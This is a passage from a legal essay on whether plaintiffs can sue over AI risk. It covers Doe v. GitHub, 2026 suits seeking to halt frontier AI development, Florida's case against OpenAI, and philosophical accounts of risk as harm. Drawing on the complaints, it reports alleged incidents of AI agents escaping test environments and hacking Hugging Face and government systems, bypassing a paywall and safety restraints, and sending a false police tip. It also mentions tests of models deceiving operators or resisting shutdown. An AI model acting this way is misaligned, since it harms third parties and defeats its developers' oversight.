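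Tigar inferred from the breadth of the training data that it included the plaintiffs' work, while McMahon inferred that their work was a tiny share of the whole. Both are true, and whether a plaintiff's work is likely to be copied depends on how often people use the product. Suppose a coding tool makes 100 million suggestions a day and copies existing code in 1% of them. If one author's work accounts for one ten-millionth of what the tool copies, the tool will copy her work about once every ten days, even though any single suggestion has only a one in a billion chance of doing so.

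That calculation is possible because the tool does the same thing millions of times and somebody has counted the results. The Fourth Circuit found a 33% chance of identity theft too low for each victim of a data breach, yet a 1% rate was useful evidence in *Doe* because it applied to every suggestion and not to the plaintiff's whole future. Someone who sues over a catastrophe has no such record, since the event can happen only once. She might have test results showing how often a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down, and a judge could treat those figures much as Tigar treated GitHub's. But they would measure only one step toward the harm, whereas Tigar considered the copied code itself the harm.

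Most of the plaintiffs' other claims failed in the May 2023 ruling, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. Tigar later dismissed their main copyright-information claims because he read the Act to apply only when the copy is identical to the original, and Copilot's versions differed slightly. He allowed an immediate appeal on that question in September 2024 (Sinatra, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, 2024). The Ninth Circuit heard the case on February 11, 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes judges unsure where to draw the line. No decision appears to have been reported. The appeal concerns only whether the copies must be identical, so it does not challenge Tigar's rulings on standing.

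## The 2026 state-court suits to stop frontier AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop the leading American AI companies from developing new models. Tamlyn Hunt had asked a federal judge only to keep one company's products out of Hawaii. The nonprofits avoided Article III's standing requirements, which bind only federal courts, by suing in state court. California has its own standing rules, however.

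The plaintiffs in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Public Citizen also brought the tire-pressure case that the D.C. Circuit dismissed in 2008. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint.

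### Five practices

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets a judge forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

1. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves.
2. Developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at most intellectual tasks.
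3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
4. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on both past incidents and potential future harm.

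Hacking is the easiest of the five practices for a judge to assess, because computer-crime laws already forbid it and AI agents have reportedly done it. The first two practices are forms of research, so to stop them the nonprofits will have to show that the research itself breaks some law. Nuisance may be their best claim.

The nonprofits want the judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to the Associated Press (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They seek an injunction, not damages, so the *TransUnion* rule that a risk alone cannot support damages would not apply even in federal court.

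No court has ruled on the allegations. Meta declined to comment the day the suit was filed, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported an answer to the complaint, a ruling, or an attempt to move the case to federal court.

### Agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and using websites. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with an incident in July 2026. The nonprofits allege that hundreds of agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also allege that OpenAI did not find out until days later.

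They then describe four incidents from later news reports. OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database without permission. Anthropic's models allegedly sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote-count data.

Some of these claims are less contested than others. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, write that OpenAI itself has described several cases in which its models bypassed safety restraints, including the Hugging Face hack. They also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

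The incidents give the nonprofits much better evidence than Hunt had. He described what AI "could" do, while they can point to agents that broke into computers without being told to and to a developer that took days to notice. The incidents directly support the claim that companies have deployed or tested systems that hack, but only indirectly support the claim that a catastrophe is coming, since getting past a paywall falls far short of killing people.

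### What the executives said

The nonprofits rely heavily on the defendants' own warnings. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, on "civilization destruction". They cite a Google DeepMind paper for the claim that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, which Hunt had conceded was probably a joke.

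Amodei's estimate is the most useful of these because it is a number. At 25%, it is slightly higher than the 23% chance of disclosure in *TransUnion*, which Justice Thomas thought was plainly enough. However, Amodei was estimating how AI as a whole would turn out. He did not say how much of the risk came from Anthropic, how many people would be hurt, or when. A judge would need the timing as well as the total to decide whether the harm was imminent. A 25% risk spread evenly over 20 years, for example, is about 1.4% a year.

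The nonprofits also cite a document Anthropic filed with securities regulators two days before the suit, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. The filing is probably better evidence than an interview, because a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such a filing. But lawyers write these warnings broadly to protect the company, and this one concerns the size of the harm, not its probability.

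The warning about insurance could still help the nonprofits get an injunction. Courts usually refuse one if money could adequately compensate the plaintiff later, but that reason would not apply if neither insurers nor the company could pay for the harm. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors when it passed the Price-Anderson Act.

### Doctors who did not prescribe the drug

The nonprofits probably chose state court because of the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. The case concerned mifepristone, which ends early pregnancies. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the drug's approved use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten, let some providers other than doctors prescribe it, and cut the required office visits from three to one. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement to collect the drug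 in person. Several doctors and medical associations that opposed abortion sued, arguing that the FDA had made the drug less safe.

None of the plaintiffs prescribed or took mifepristone, and the FDA's changes did not require them to do anything. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous Court that plaintiffs who challenge the regulation of other people must show how it injures them, which is usually difficult. The doctors said they would have to treat women with complications and have less time for other patients. Kavanaugh replied that on this theory an emergency-room doctor could challenge a higher speed limit because she might treat more crash victims, and a pediatrician could sue a school over a new football league because of the concussions.

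These examples are a little unfair to the doctors, who worked in the specialty that would treat the complications, but they illustrate the Court's concern. Almost any dangerous policy creates extra work for someone, so if extra work were enough for standing, a professional could challenge nearly any policy related to her job. A computer-security expert who expected more work because of AI-driven hacking would have the same difficulty in federal court.

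The medical associations also sued on their own behalf. They had paid for studies of the drug, petitioned the FDA and campaigned to inform the public, which left less money for their other work. Kavanaugh wrote that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against something. Otherwise, he reasoned, any organization could challenge almost any policy it disliked after spending a single dollar to oppose it. *Clapper* had applied similar reasoning to people who spent money on precautions.

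According to Swenson, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the harms that the companies' models threaten to cause. A federal judge would probably compare them to the medical associations. The comparison applies whether the defendant is a government agency or a company, because the Court was deciding what counts as an injury to an organization.

The doctors warned that if they could not sue, perhaps nobody could. Kavanaugh was not sure this was true, but said the Court had long rejected the "if not us, who?" argument. He left disputes that nobody has standing to bring to the political process, and made no exception for harms that elections cannot repair. He did not need to consider one in the mifepristone case, because Congress or the FDA could tighten the rules if complications increased.

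### Housing Opportunities Made Equal

The medical associations had relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Housing Opportunities Made Equal, a nonprofit in Richmond, Virginia, sent a Black tester and a white tester to ask about apartments owned by Havens Realty. Havens allegedly told the white tester that apartments were available but told the Black tester that none were. The nonprofit sued Havens under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids racial discrimination in housing.

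The Supreme Court let the nonprofit sue because it ran a counseling and referral service for people looking for homes. If Havens's lies had "perceptibly impaired" that service and drained its resources, the nonprofit had suffered a concrete injury. Many lower courts came to read the decision broadly, letting an organization sue if the defendant's conduct frustrated its mission and led it to spend money in response.

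Kavanaugh called *Havens* "an unusual case" and refused to extend it. He stressed that the defendant in *Havens* had interfered directly with the nonprofit's core business by giving it false information, and he compared the nonprofit to a shop that sues a manufacturer for supplying defective goods. The medical associations had chosen to respond to an FDA policy they opposed, but the FDA had not interfered with them in this way.

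The distinction makes sense, but it can be hard to apply. A counseling service spends more when a landlord lies to it, and also when the landlord lies to its clients and they come for help. The first case is close to *Havens*, while the second looks more like the doctors' claim, even though the service may spend the same amount in both.

An AI safety group could still use *Havens* if a company's product disrupted something the group did. If an agent broke into the group's website and destroyed its records, or a chatbot gave false directions to people calling its helpline, the group would have an ordinary injury. For the same reason, Hugging Face and the University of New Mexico are more natural federal plaintiffs than the nonprofits. They could seek damages for any loss they suffered. To get an injunction, they would also have to show that agents were likely to attack them again. Adolph Lyons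 could not show that his own injury was likely to recur. After thousands of incidents, another attack on somebody is almost certain, but no one can tell from those incidents who will be attacked next.

### Lost money or property

A plaintiff who wins in state court may still have to defend the judgment in the US Supreme Court. In *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish* (1989), the Court reviewed a case that Arizona taxpayers and a teachers' association had won in state court but probably could not have brought in federal court. The justices reasoned that the judgment itself injured the mining companies that had lost. If the nonprofits won an injunction, the AI companies could likewise ask the Court to review any federal question in the case, such as a free-speech defense.

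California sets its own limits on standing, and they are stricter for the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) than for many other laws. The UCL once let anyone sue on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used it to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial violations without an injured client. In 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an "injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice. Even a well-founded fear of catastrophe does not meet that test. A high probability of death does not meet it either, because death is not a loss of money or property and has not happened yet.

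The California Supreme Court has made the test easier for organizations to meet. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of discouraging doctors in its network from referring patients to providers outside it. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, thought the policy was illegal and estimated that its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating it and helping doctors respond. The trial judge ruled that the association had lost nothing, and an appeals court agreed.

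In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that an organization pays for its staff's time, so it loses something of value when it has to move them from other work. At an assumed $60 an hour, the association had lost $12,000 to $15,000 in staff time. The court had held in an earlier case that any nontrivial loss is enough.

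The court imposed conditions to stop organizations from inventing injuries. The organization must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, and it must have spent the money in response to a practice that threatens that mission. Money spent on suing or preparing to sue does not count.

The nonprofits' claim that they diverted resources fits this decision well. They will need evidence of what their staff stopped doing, for how long and why. Organizations that already worked on AI before July could find this harder to prove than others, because the companies might argue that responding to AI incidents was their planned work. Staff hours spent helping people after a hack would count, but not hours spent collecting evidence for the complaint.

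The nonprofits also have to connect their loss to the practices they want to stop. The time they spent on the Hugging Face incident resulted from agents hacking other systems, and less obviously from research on superintelligence, which nobody has yet built. The nonprofits can reply that the *Aetna* decision covers spending in response to a practice that "threatens" an organization's mission, and that the research is already under way. However, the doctors' association in *Aetna* was responding to a policy that the company had already adopted and applied.

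The companies can also argue that diverted staff time no longer counts as an "injury in fact". Proposition 64's stated purpose refers to standing under the US Constitution, and the California Supreme Court has said that voters meant the phrase to carry its federal meaning. The companies can contend that *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, decided eleven months after *Aetna*, narrowed that meaning. The nonprofits can answer that, according to the California court, anyone who has personally lost money has also suffered an injury in fact. That answer is probably enough for a trial judge, who has to follow *Aetna* until the California Supreme Court changes it.

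If the nonprofits have standing, they will have shown it with payroll records, without having to prove how likely a catastrophe is. The neighbors in *Duke Power* avoided the same question by relying on the harm from nuclear plants warming nearby lakes. The judge would still have to consider the danger when deciding whether the practices are illegal and whether to forbid them.

A California judge can also decline to decide a UCL case for reasons similar to those federal courts give. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a state appeals court refused to use the law to rule on how insurers paid for medical care, because the judge would have had to make complex economic policy and act as a regulator. An order to stop developing frontier AI would raise the same concern, since the judge would have to define a new model, decide which research the order covered and supervise five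 of the largest companies in the world. The nonprofits might do better to seek a narrower order, such as a ban on giving AI agents internet access during testing until the company can contain them.

### A nuisance that affects everyone

California law lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. The rule comes from the English law that Justice Thomas discussed in *Spokeo*, which left harms to the whole community to public officials. California courts have often required an injury that differs from everyone else's in kind, not just in degree.

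In *Venuto v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1971), residents of Santa Clara County complained that a factory's emissions had aggravated their allergies and breathing disorders. A state appeals court held that they could not sue for public nuisance because their injuries differed from their neighbors' only in severity. In 2009, however, another appeals court allowed a five-year-old girl with asthma to sue over tobacco smoke in the outdoor areas of her apartment complex.

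Under the stricter approach, the rule would work badly for catastrophic risk, because a disaster that killed everyone would injure nobody "specially" and so no private person could challenge it as a nuisance. Federal law is more permissive on this point, since the Supreme Court accepted in *Akins* that people can sue over a concrete harm even if everybody shares it.

The nonprofits may avoid the special-injury rule because they sued under the UCL. California courts have long let plaintiffs use that law to enforce other laws that give them no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, a company used it to sue shops for selling cigarettes to children, although only prosecutors could enforce the criminal law against such sales. Similarly, the nonprofits could use nuisance law to show that a practice is unlawful and their lost staff time to establish standing.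 The companies will presumably reply that this would make the special-injury rule meaningless, since almost any nuisance caused by a business involves a business practice.

### What happens if the companies go to federal court

A defendant can move a case from state to federal court, a step called removal, if the plaintiff could have filed it there. The defendant normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to do so. If any of the five companies received the complaint on the day of filing, its deadline for removal falls in mid-December 2026.

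The companies would first need grounds for a federal court to hear a claim under California law. They could argue that the two sides come from different states, but a defendant generally cannot remove a case to federal court on that ground when it was sued in its home state, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. Some courts allow such a removal before a local defendant has been formally served. The companies could also argue that the case depends on federal law, and that argument would be stronger if the nonprofits used a federal statute to show that a practice is unlawful.

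The side that wants a federal court to hear a case has to show that the court has jurisdiction, which requires standing. To keep the case in federal court, the companies would therefore have to argue that the nonprofits have a concrete injury that an injunction would probably cure, though they would surely prefer to argue the opposite.

The defendants also could not remove the case to federal court and then have it dismissed for lack of standing. Federal law requires a judge who finds no jurisdiction over a removed case to send it back to state court. In *Collier v. SP Plus Corp.* (2018), two drivers sued a parking company in an Illinois court because its receipts showed the expiration dates of their credit cards. The company removed the case and then asked the federal judge to dismiss it because the drivers had no concrete injury. The judge dismissed it, but the Seventh Circuit reversed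 and ordered him to return the case to state court.

Hunt lost because he filed in federal court himself, so there was no state court to send the case back to. If the nonprofits' case were removed to federal court and a judge found the same defects, it would return to state court in San Francisco a few months later. The nonprofits could still lose there. In 2022 a California appeals court required a concrete injury even for a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, though other panels have since disagreed with its general approach.

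### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's suit against OpenAI has already moved to federal court and back to state court. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes an 80-page complaint with ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. The state wants damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

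Florida mainly alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy group EPIC, the state alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children who were considering suicide. The Florida Attorney General's Office also alleges that tens of thousands of the state's ChatGPT users are under 13. The original complaint concerned harms that had allegedly already happened, not human extinction.

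OpenAI removed the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. One of Florida's claims relied on a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. Florida replied that it had also alleged many deceptive practices unrelated to that Act (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). It called OpenAI's arguments for federal jurisdiction "frivolous" and "preposterous" (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

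The federal court sent the case back to state court in September, after OpenAI's removal had kept it out for much of the summer. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) explains that a state consumer-protection claim did not become federal merely because it was based on a violation of federal law. The judge also found that Congress had not taken over the field so completely that any state claim in it counts as federal. The ruling does not bind judges in California, but the nonprofits could cite it if the companies made a similar argument.

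On September 28, less than three weeks later, Florida asked the state judge for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Florida also wants to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety, and restrict features that make the chatbot seem human or prolong conversations. As evidence, the state cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents allegedly hacked Hugging Face, attacked the programming service RubyGems, and tried to break into US government sites.

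The state's lawyers called this a rare case in which the defendants had publicly endorsed the injunction, and wrote, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This is overstated, because Altman's general support for slowing down does not mean he agrees to let a judge in Highlands County decide when OpenAI may train a model. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

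OpenAI also said it had paused training its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards. On the day Florida filed its motion, Walker and Lotz described the pause as recently announced, so the motion probably did not cause it. OpenAI can argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary, while Florida can argue that the pause shows OpenAI is able to stop, and that nothing prevents it from resuming. In mid-November, Claims Journal reported that the motion was still pending.

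### Plaintiffs who do not need an injury

Uthmeier does not have to show that OpenAI has harmed him, because Florida's consumer-protection law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone who has violated it or is "likely to violate" it. The judge must therefore decide whether OpenAI is breaking the law or probably will, not whether a particular person faces a substantial risk. Florida would probably have had standing in federal court too, where judges recognize a state's interest in enforcing its own laws.

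California officials have the same advantage under the UCL. The attorney general, district attorneys and the lawyers for some cities and counties can sue without having lost money or property, and they can collect penalties that private plaintiffs cannot. If one of them filed the nonprofits' complaint, the dispute over staff time would not arise.

Other states have followed Florida. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits filed on October 14 by the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each state sued in its own courts, but the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and they cite, as Hunt had, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa added a separate count over the testing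 of autonomous agents.

The eight states want accurate advertising, and according to Claims Journal, they are also seeking an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Nobody currently knows how to guarantee that, so the order might amount to a ban.

Such requests are hard to support with the states' deception claims, because injunctions normally match the violation, and the natural remedy for a false claim about safety is an order to stop making it. OpenAI could remove much of the deception case by saying truthfully that its models were dangerous, without making them any safer. The states will need their nuisance or negligence claims, or Iowa's count about testing, to justify an order about development. They can get into court more easily than the nonprofits, but their deception claims give them a less direct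 argument for stopping research.

Unlike Hunt, public officials can also demand a company's documents before they sue. Bot Mutiny notes that, according to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. The commission does not have to show a personal injury to do that.

The drawback is that officials decide whether to act, and private people usually cannot force them to. Florida's priorities include children's safety and privacy as well as rogue agents, and it could settle for better parental controls. A later attorney general could drop the case. A private plaintiff who cares only about catastrophe would have no say in either decision.

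People who say they have already been hurt can sue without waiting for an official to do so. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day, after a dozen earlier ones in California courts. These plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's products harmed them or their relatives. They can establish standing with little difficulty, but proof that a chatbot encouraged a suicide would not by itself justify an order against training more capable models.

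### Users who want faster AI

In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued AI companies for the opposite reason. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow AI development. The suit does not name Meta, which the nonprofits sued.

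Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, even if each could lawfully do so alone. OpenAI could pause its own training without breaking this rule, but a promise by several companies to pause together might break it. The companies would presumably argue that they were cooperating on safety.

Customers in antitrust cases usually claim that they paid too much or received a worse product because competitors did not compete. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that a consumer who pays an inflated price has suffered an injury to her property. Federal antitrust law also allows injunctions against "threatened loss or damage", so customers can sue before the harm occurs, but they must still meet Article III's standing requirements. A chatbot subscriber could argue that her $20 a month would have bought a better model if the companies had not agreed to slow down.

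If AI companies agreed to slow development, a subscriber's injury would be small but familiar and personal, so she might have standing to challenge the agreement in federal court. Someone who feared that faster development would kill her might not have standing to sue over that risk. The subscriber would still have to show what the companies would have released without the agreement and when, and a judge who followed *Clapper* strictly could find that showing speculative too.

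## What the decisions assume about risk as an injury

A chatbot subscriber with a claim over $20 might establish standing in federal court more easily than someone who fears that AI will kill her. Judges seldom state the assumptions about risk that lead to this odd result. The table compares eleven of the decisions. Adolph Lyons never gave a figure for his risk, so his row uses the crude estimate based on Justice Marshall's numbers.

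| Case | Probability claimed | Harm | Who shares the risk | Human choices before the harm | Relief sought | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000 over a lifetime | Nonfatal skin cancer | Everyone | Few, once growers use the gas | Stricter rule | Yes |
| *Public Citizen* (2008) | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000 over a lifetime | Death in a crash | Everyone who rides in cars | Drivers' | Stricter rule | No |
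| *Lyons* (1983) | About 1 in 17,000 a year | Chokehold, sometimes fatal | Los Angeles residents | Police officers' and his own | Injunction | No |
| *Remijas* (2015) | 2.6% of cards already misused | Card fraud | Holders of 350,000 cards | Hackers' | Damages | Yes |
| *TransUnion* (2021) | 23% in seven months | Terrorist label reaching a lender | 8,185 class members | Lenders' | Damages | No, for 6,332 |
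| *Beck* (2017) | 33% | Identity theft | 7,400 patients | A thief's | Damages and injunction | No |
| *Department of Commerce* (2019) | Likely, on the trial judge's forecast | Lost federal funds | Several states | Millions of households' | Removal of a census question | Yes |
| *Massachusetts* (2007) | No figure, but loss under way | Lost coastline | Everyone, though the state owned the land | Drivers' and other countries' | Order to reconsider | Yes |
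| *Clapper* (2013) | No figure | Intercepted calls | People who call likely targets | Officials' and judges' | Declaration and injunction | No |
| *Sancho* (2010) | No figure | Destruction of the Earth | Everyone | None, once the beams collide | Injunction | No |
| *Hunt* (2025) | No figure | Lost jobs, misinformation and other harms | Everyone in Hawaii | Developers', employers' and users' | Injunction | No |

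The D.C. Circuit (2006) accepted a 1 in 200,000 chance of harm in the methyl bromide case, while the Fourth Circuit rejected a 1 in 3 chance in the stolen-laptop case. Skin cancer is worse than identity theft, but not by enough to explain the different rulings. If a fraud victim loses $1,000, a one-third chance of fraud is an expected loss of about $333. For a 1 in 200,000 chance of skin cancer to equal that expected loss, the cancer would have to count as a loss of about $67 million, more than six times the $10 million figure for a life.

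The number of people at risk doesn't explain the different outcomes, since the methyl bromide challengers had standing even though everyone shared that danger, while the veterans lacked it even though only 7,400 patients shared the danger from the laptop. The type of relief doesn't explain them either. The veterans sought an injunction as well as damages, and they lost four years before *TransUnion*.

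The column on human choices best fits the outcomes in this pair. Methyl bromide thins the ozone layer without any further human choice, whereas a veteran loses money only if a thief uses the data. But the column fits the other outcomes in the table poorly. The states in the census case won although their injury depended on the choices of millions of households, and the Neiman Marcus customers won although theirs depended on hackers. Sancho and Wagner lost although the harm they feared would have come entirely from physical processes.

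Who supplied the evidence, which the table doesn't show, may be a better explanation. In the methyl bromide case, the figures came from EPA and an industry expert, both arguing against NRDC. Neiman Marcus itself knew of the 9,200 cards with fraudulent charges. In *Doe v. GitHub*, the 1% copying rate came from GitHub's own research. Public Citizen, by contrast, relied on its own statistician, and the veterans' 33% came from their own side. No court has announced such a rule, and it cannot explain *TransUnion*, where the two sides agreed on the numbers. Still, a judge who distrusts forecasts has good reason to trust one from a party that would have preferred a lower number.

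### Risk as a sign of later harm

In most of these decisions, a risk matters only because harm may follow. In Justice Kavanaugh's example in *TransUnion*, a woman driving ahead of a reckless driver has lost nothing if she gets home safely. The imminence requirement rests on the same idea, because a court would have no reason to ask when the harm will arrive if exposure to the danger were already the injury. *Baur*, the mad cow case, is the main exception.

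Some tort scholars support Kavanaugh on damages. Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) argue in *Unrealized Torts* that negligence law contains no "inchoate" torts, and that people at heightened risk of an illness cannot establish a claim by calling the risk a harm. But they are describing what a plaintiff must prove to win a negligence case, not who has standing to bring one in federal court.

Philosophers have debated whether risk is a harm by looking at what they call pure risk, which never results in the harm and which the person exposed to it never learns about. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* starts with an example close to Kavanaugh's, in which a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices her. On the majority's view of the evidence, the 6,332 people whose credit reports stayed in TransUnion's files were in the pedestrian's position. Philosophers on both sides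 generally accept Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests, but they disagree about whether a risk alone can set back an interest.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that risk can itself be a harm. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one on them lowers their welfare even if nothing further happens. She reasons that people prefer not to face a chance of harm, and that thwarting a person's preference harms that person. On her account, the risk must be objective, meaning a real frequency in the world and not just somebody's belief.

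If courts agreed with Finkelstein, they would have to abandon the damages rule in *TransUnion*, because the company would have harmed all 8,185 class members by putting them at risk. Her view would also support *Baur* and the D.C. Circuit's statement that a 1 in 200,000 risk was enough. However, it sets no minimum level of risk, since people would rather avoid tiny risks too. One could also object that people dislike risk only because they dislike what it may lead to. If so, someone who escapes the harm has got what she really wanted. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the view that unwanted risks can harm people, but acknowledges that most writers reject it.

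Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, objects in particular to treating risk as a frequency. He argues that imposing a risk in that sense should not be a tort, at least if a tort requires harm. His objection applies directly to NRDC's figure, which came from dividing an expected number of cancers by a population. That calculation gives the rate at which people are expected to fall ill, but very little information about any one member of the population.

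Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, makes a narrower claim than Finkelstein. It covers people who, in order to harm someone, intentionally raise her chance of harm without her consent. Such an act treats the victim as a target and sets back her interest in dignity, whether or not she finds out. In Placani's example, someone fires a gun at a person in a coma. The shot takes away no choices the victim could have made, but it still denies her worth as a person. This harm is distinct from the injury the shooter is trying to cause, so Placani can call the risk a harm without arguing in a circle.

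Placani's account would give a claim to the sleeping man who narrowly escapes a hatchet, though assault law does not protect him. It would change little else about standing, because hardly any defendant in the table was trying to hurt anyone. The thief who took the veterans' laptop may have meant harm, but the veterans did not sue the thief. Placani thinks reckless or negligent risks can also damage dignity, but she does not work out which ones do. A plaintiff suing an AI company would need to argue that the risk the company created is one of them, because a company that builds a dangerous system does not normally intend a catastrophe.

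Stephen Perry argues in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) that putting someone at risk does not in itself harm her. He distinguishes core interests, such as not being physically injured, from second-order interests that exist to protect them. A person's interest in others not putting her at risk is second-order, and in Perry's view setting it back does not harm her. Putting her at risk may still violate her rights, because the law can protect a second-order interest to keep the core one safe. He compares this to trespass, where a landowner has a right to keep strangers off his land even when a particular stranger does no damage.

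Perry's argument supports both sides in *TransUnion*. If he is right, Kavanaugh was correct that a risk is not a harm, but Justice Thomas, who also used trespass as an example, was correct that people can have valid claims without being harmed. Standing then depends on what counts as an injury in fact. Scalia defined it in *Lujan* as "an invasion of a legally protected interest". Under that wording alone, violating a statute that protects people from risk could injure them. The Court has since ruled out most such injuries by requiring that an injury resemble a traditional harm.

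### The perfect predictor

Rowe also argues that a risk cannot be a harm, on either understanding of risk. One understanding treats risk as a matter of belief. Suppose Beth aims a revolver at Adam without his knowledge. She thinks it holds one live round and five empty chambers, but the round is a blank she loaded by mistake. The 1 in 6 chance of killing him exists only in her mind, so it cannot set back his interests.

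Rowe asks when the harm begins if risk is objective. In his second example, Beth connects a gun to a lottery machine with 20 balls, and the gun will shoot Adam if ball 13 comes out. There is no risk before she starts the machine, and the outcome is settled once a ball comes out, so the risk could harm Adam only while the balls are spinning. Rowe then imagines a perfect predictor who knows that ball 13 will not come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine, so the spinning itself does not harm Adam.

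A court deciding on damages is in much the same position as the predictor. By the time of the *TransUnion* trial, the court knew whose reports had reached a lender during the seven months in the record. Rowe's argument therefore supports the damages rule, but it gives no reason to refuse an injunction. A judge who must decide before the outcome is known is like a guardian who has no predictor to consult while the balls are still spinning, and a sensible guardian would then pay to stop the machine.

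Stefánsson answers in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that the true odds are those an ideal reasoner would give after learning everything it is possible to know. If a perfect predictor is possible and knows that Adam will be safe, Adam was never at risk. Otherwise the risk is a fact about his situation, and it can set back his interest in safety as soon as the machine starts. This view supports Thomas, who measured the class members' risk from the beginning of the period. But a judge cannot consult an ideal reasoner, so plaintiffs would still need ordinary evidence of the odds.

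In *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, Maheshwari (2024) explains why imposing a risk is wrong without calling the risk a harm. In her example, Bill plays Russian roulette on Joe for fun while Joe is asleep, and no bullet fires. She argues that what Bill did was wrong because killing Joe would be wrong. She adds that risking a more serious wrong is generally more wrong, other things being equal.

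Maheshwari, like the courts, holds that a risk matters because of the later harm, but this account suggests that courts should give more weight to how bad that harm would be. The account explains what is wrong with the defendant's act but does not identify an injured plaintiff. It therefore better justifies a suit by a state attorney general, who needs only a violation of the law, than a suit by Joe.

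### How likely and how bad

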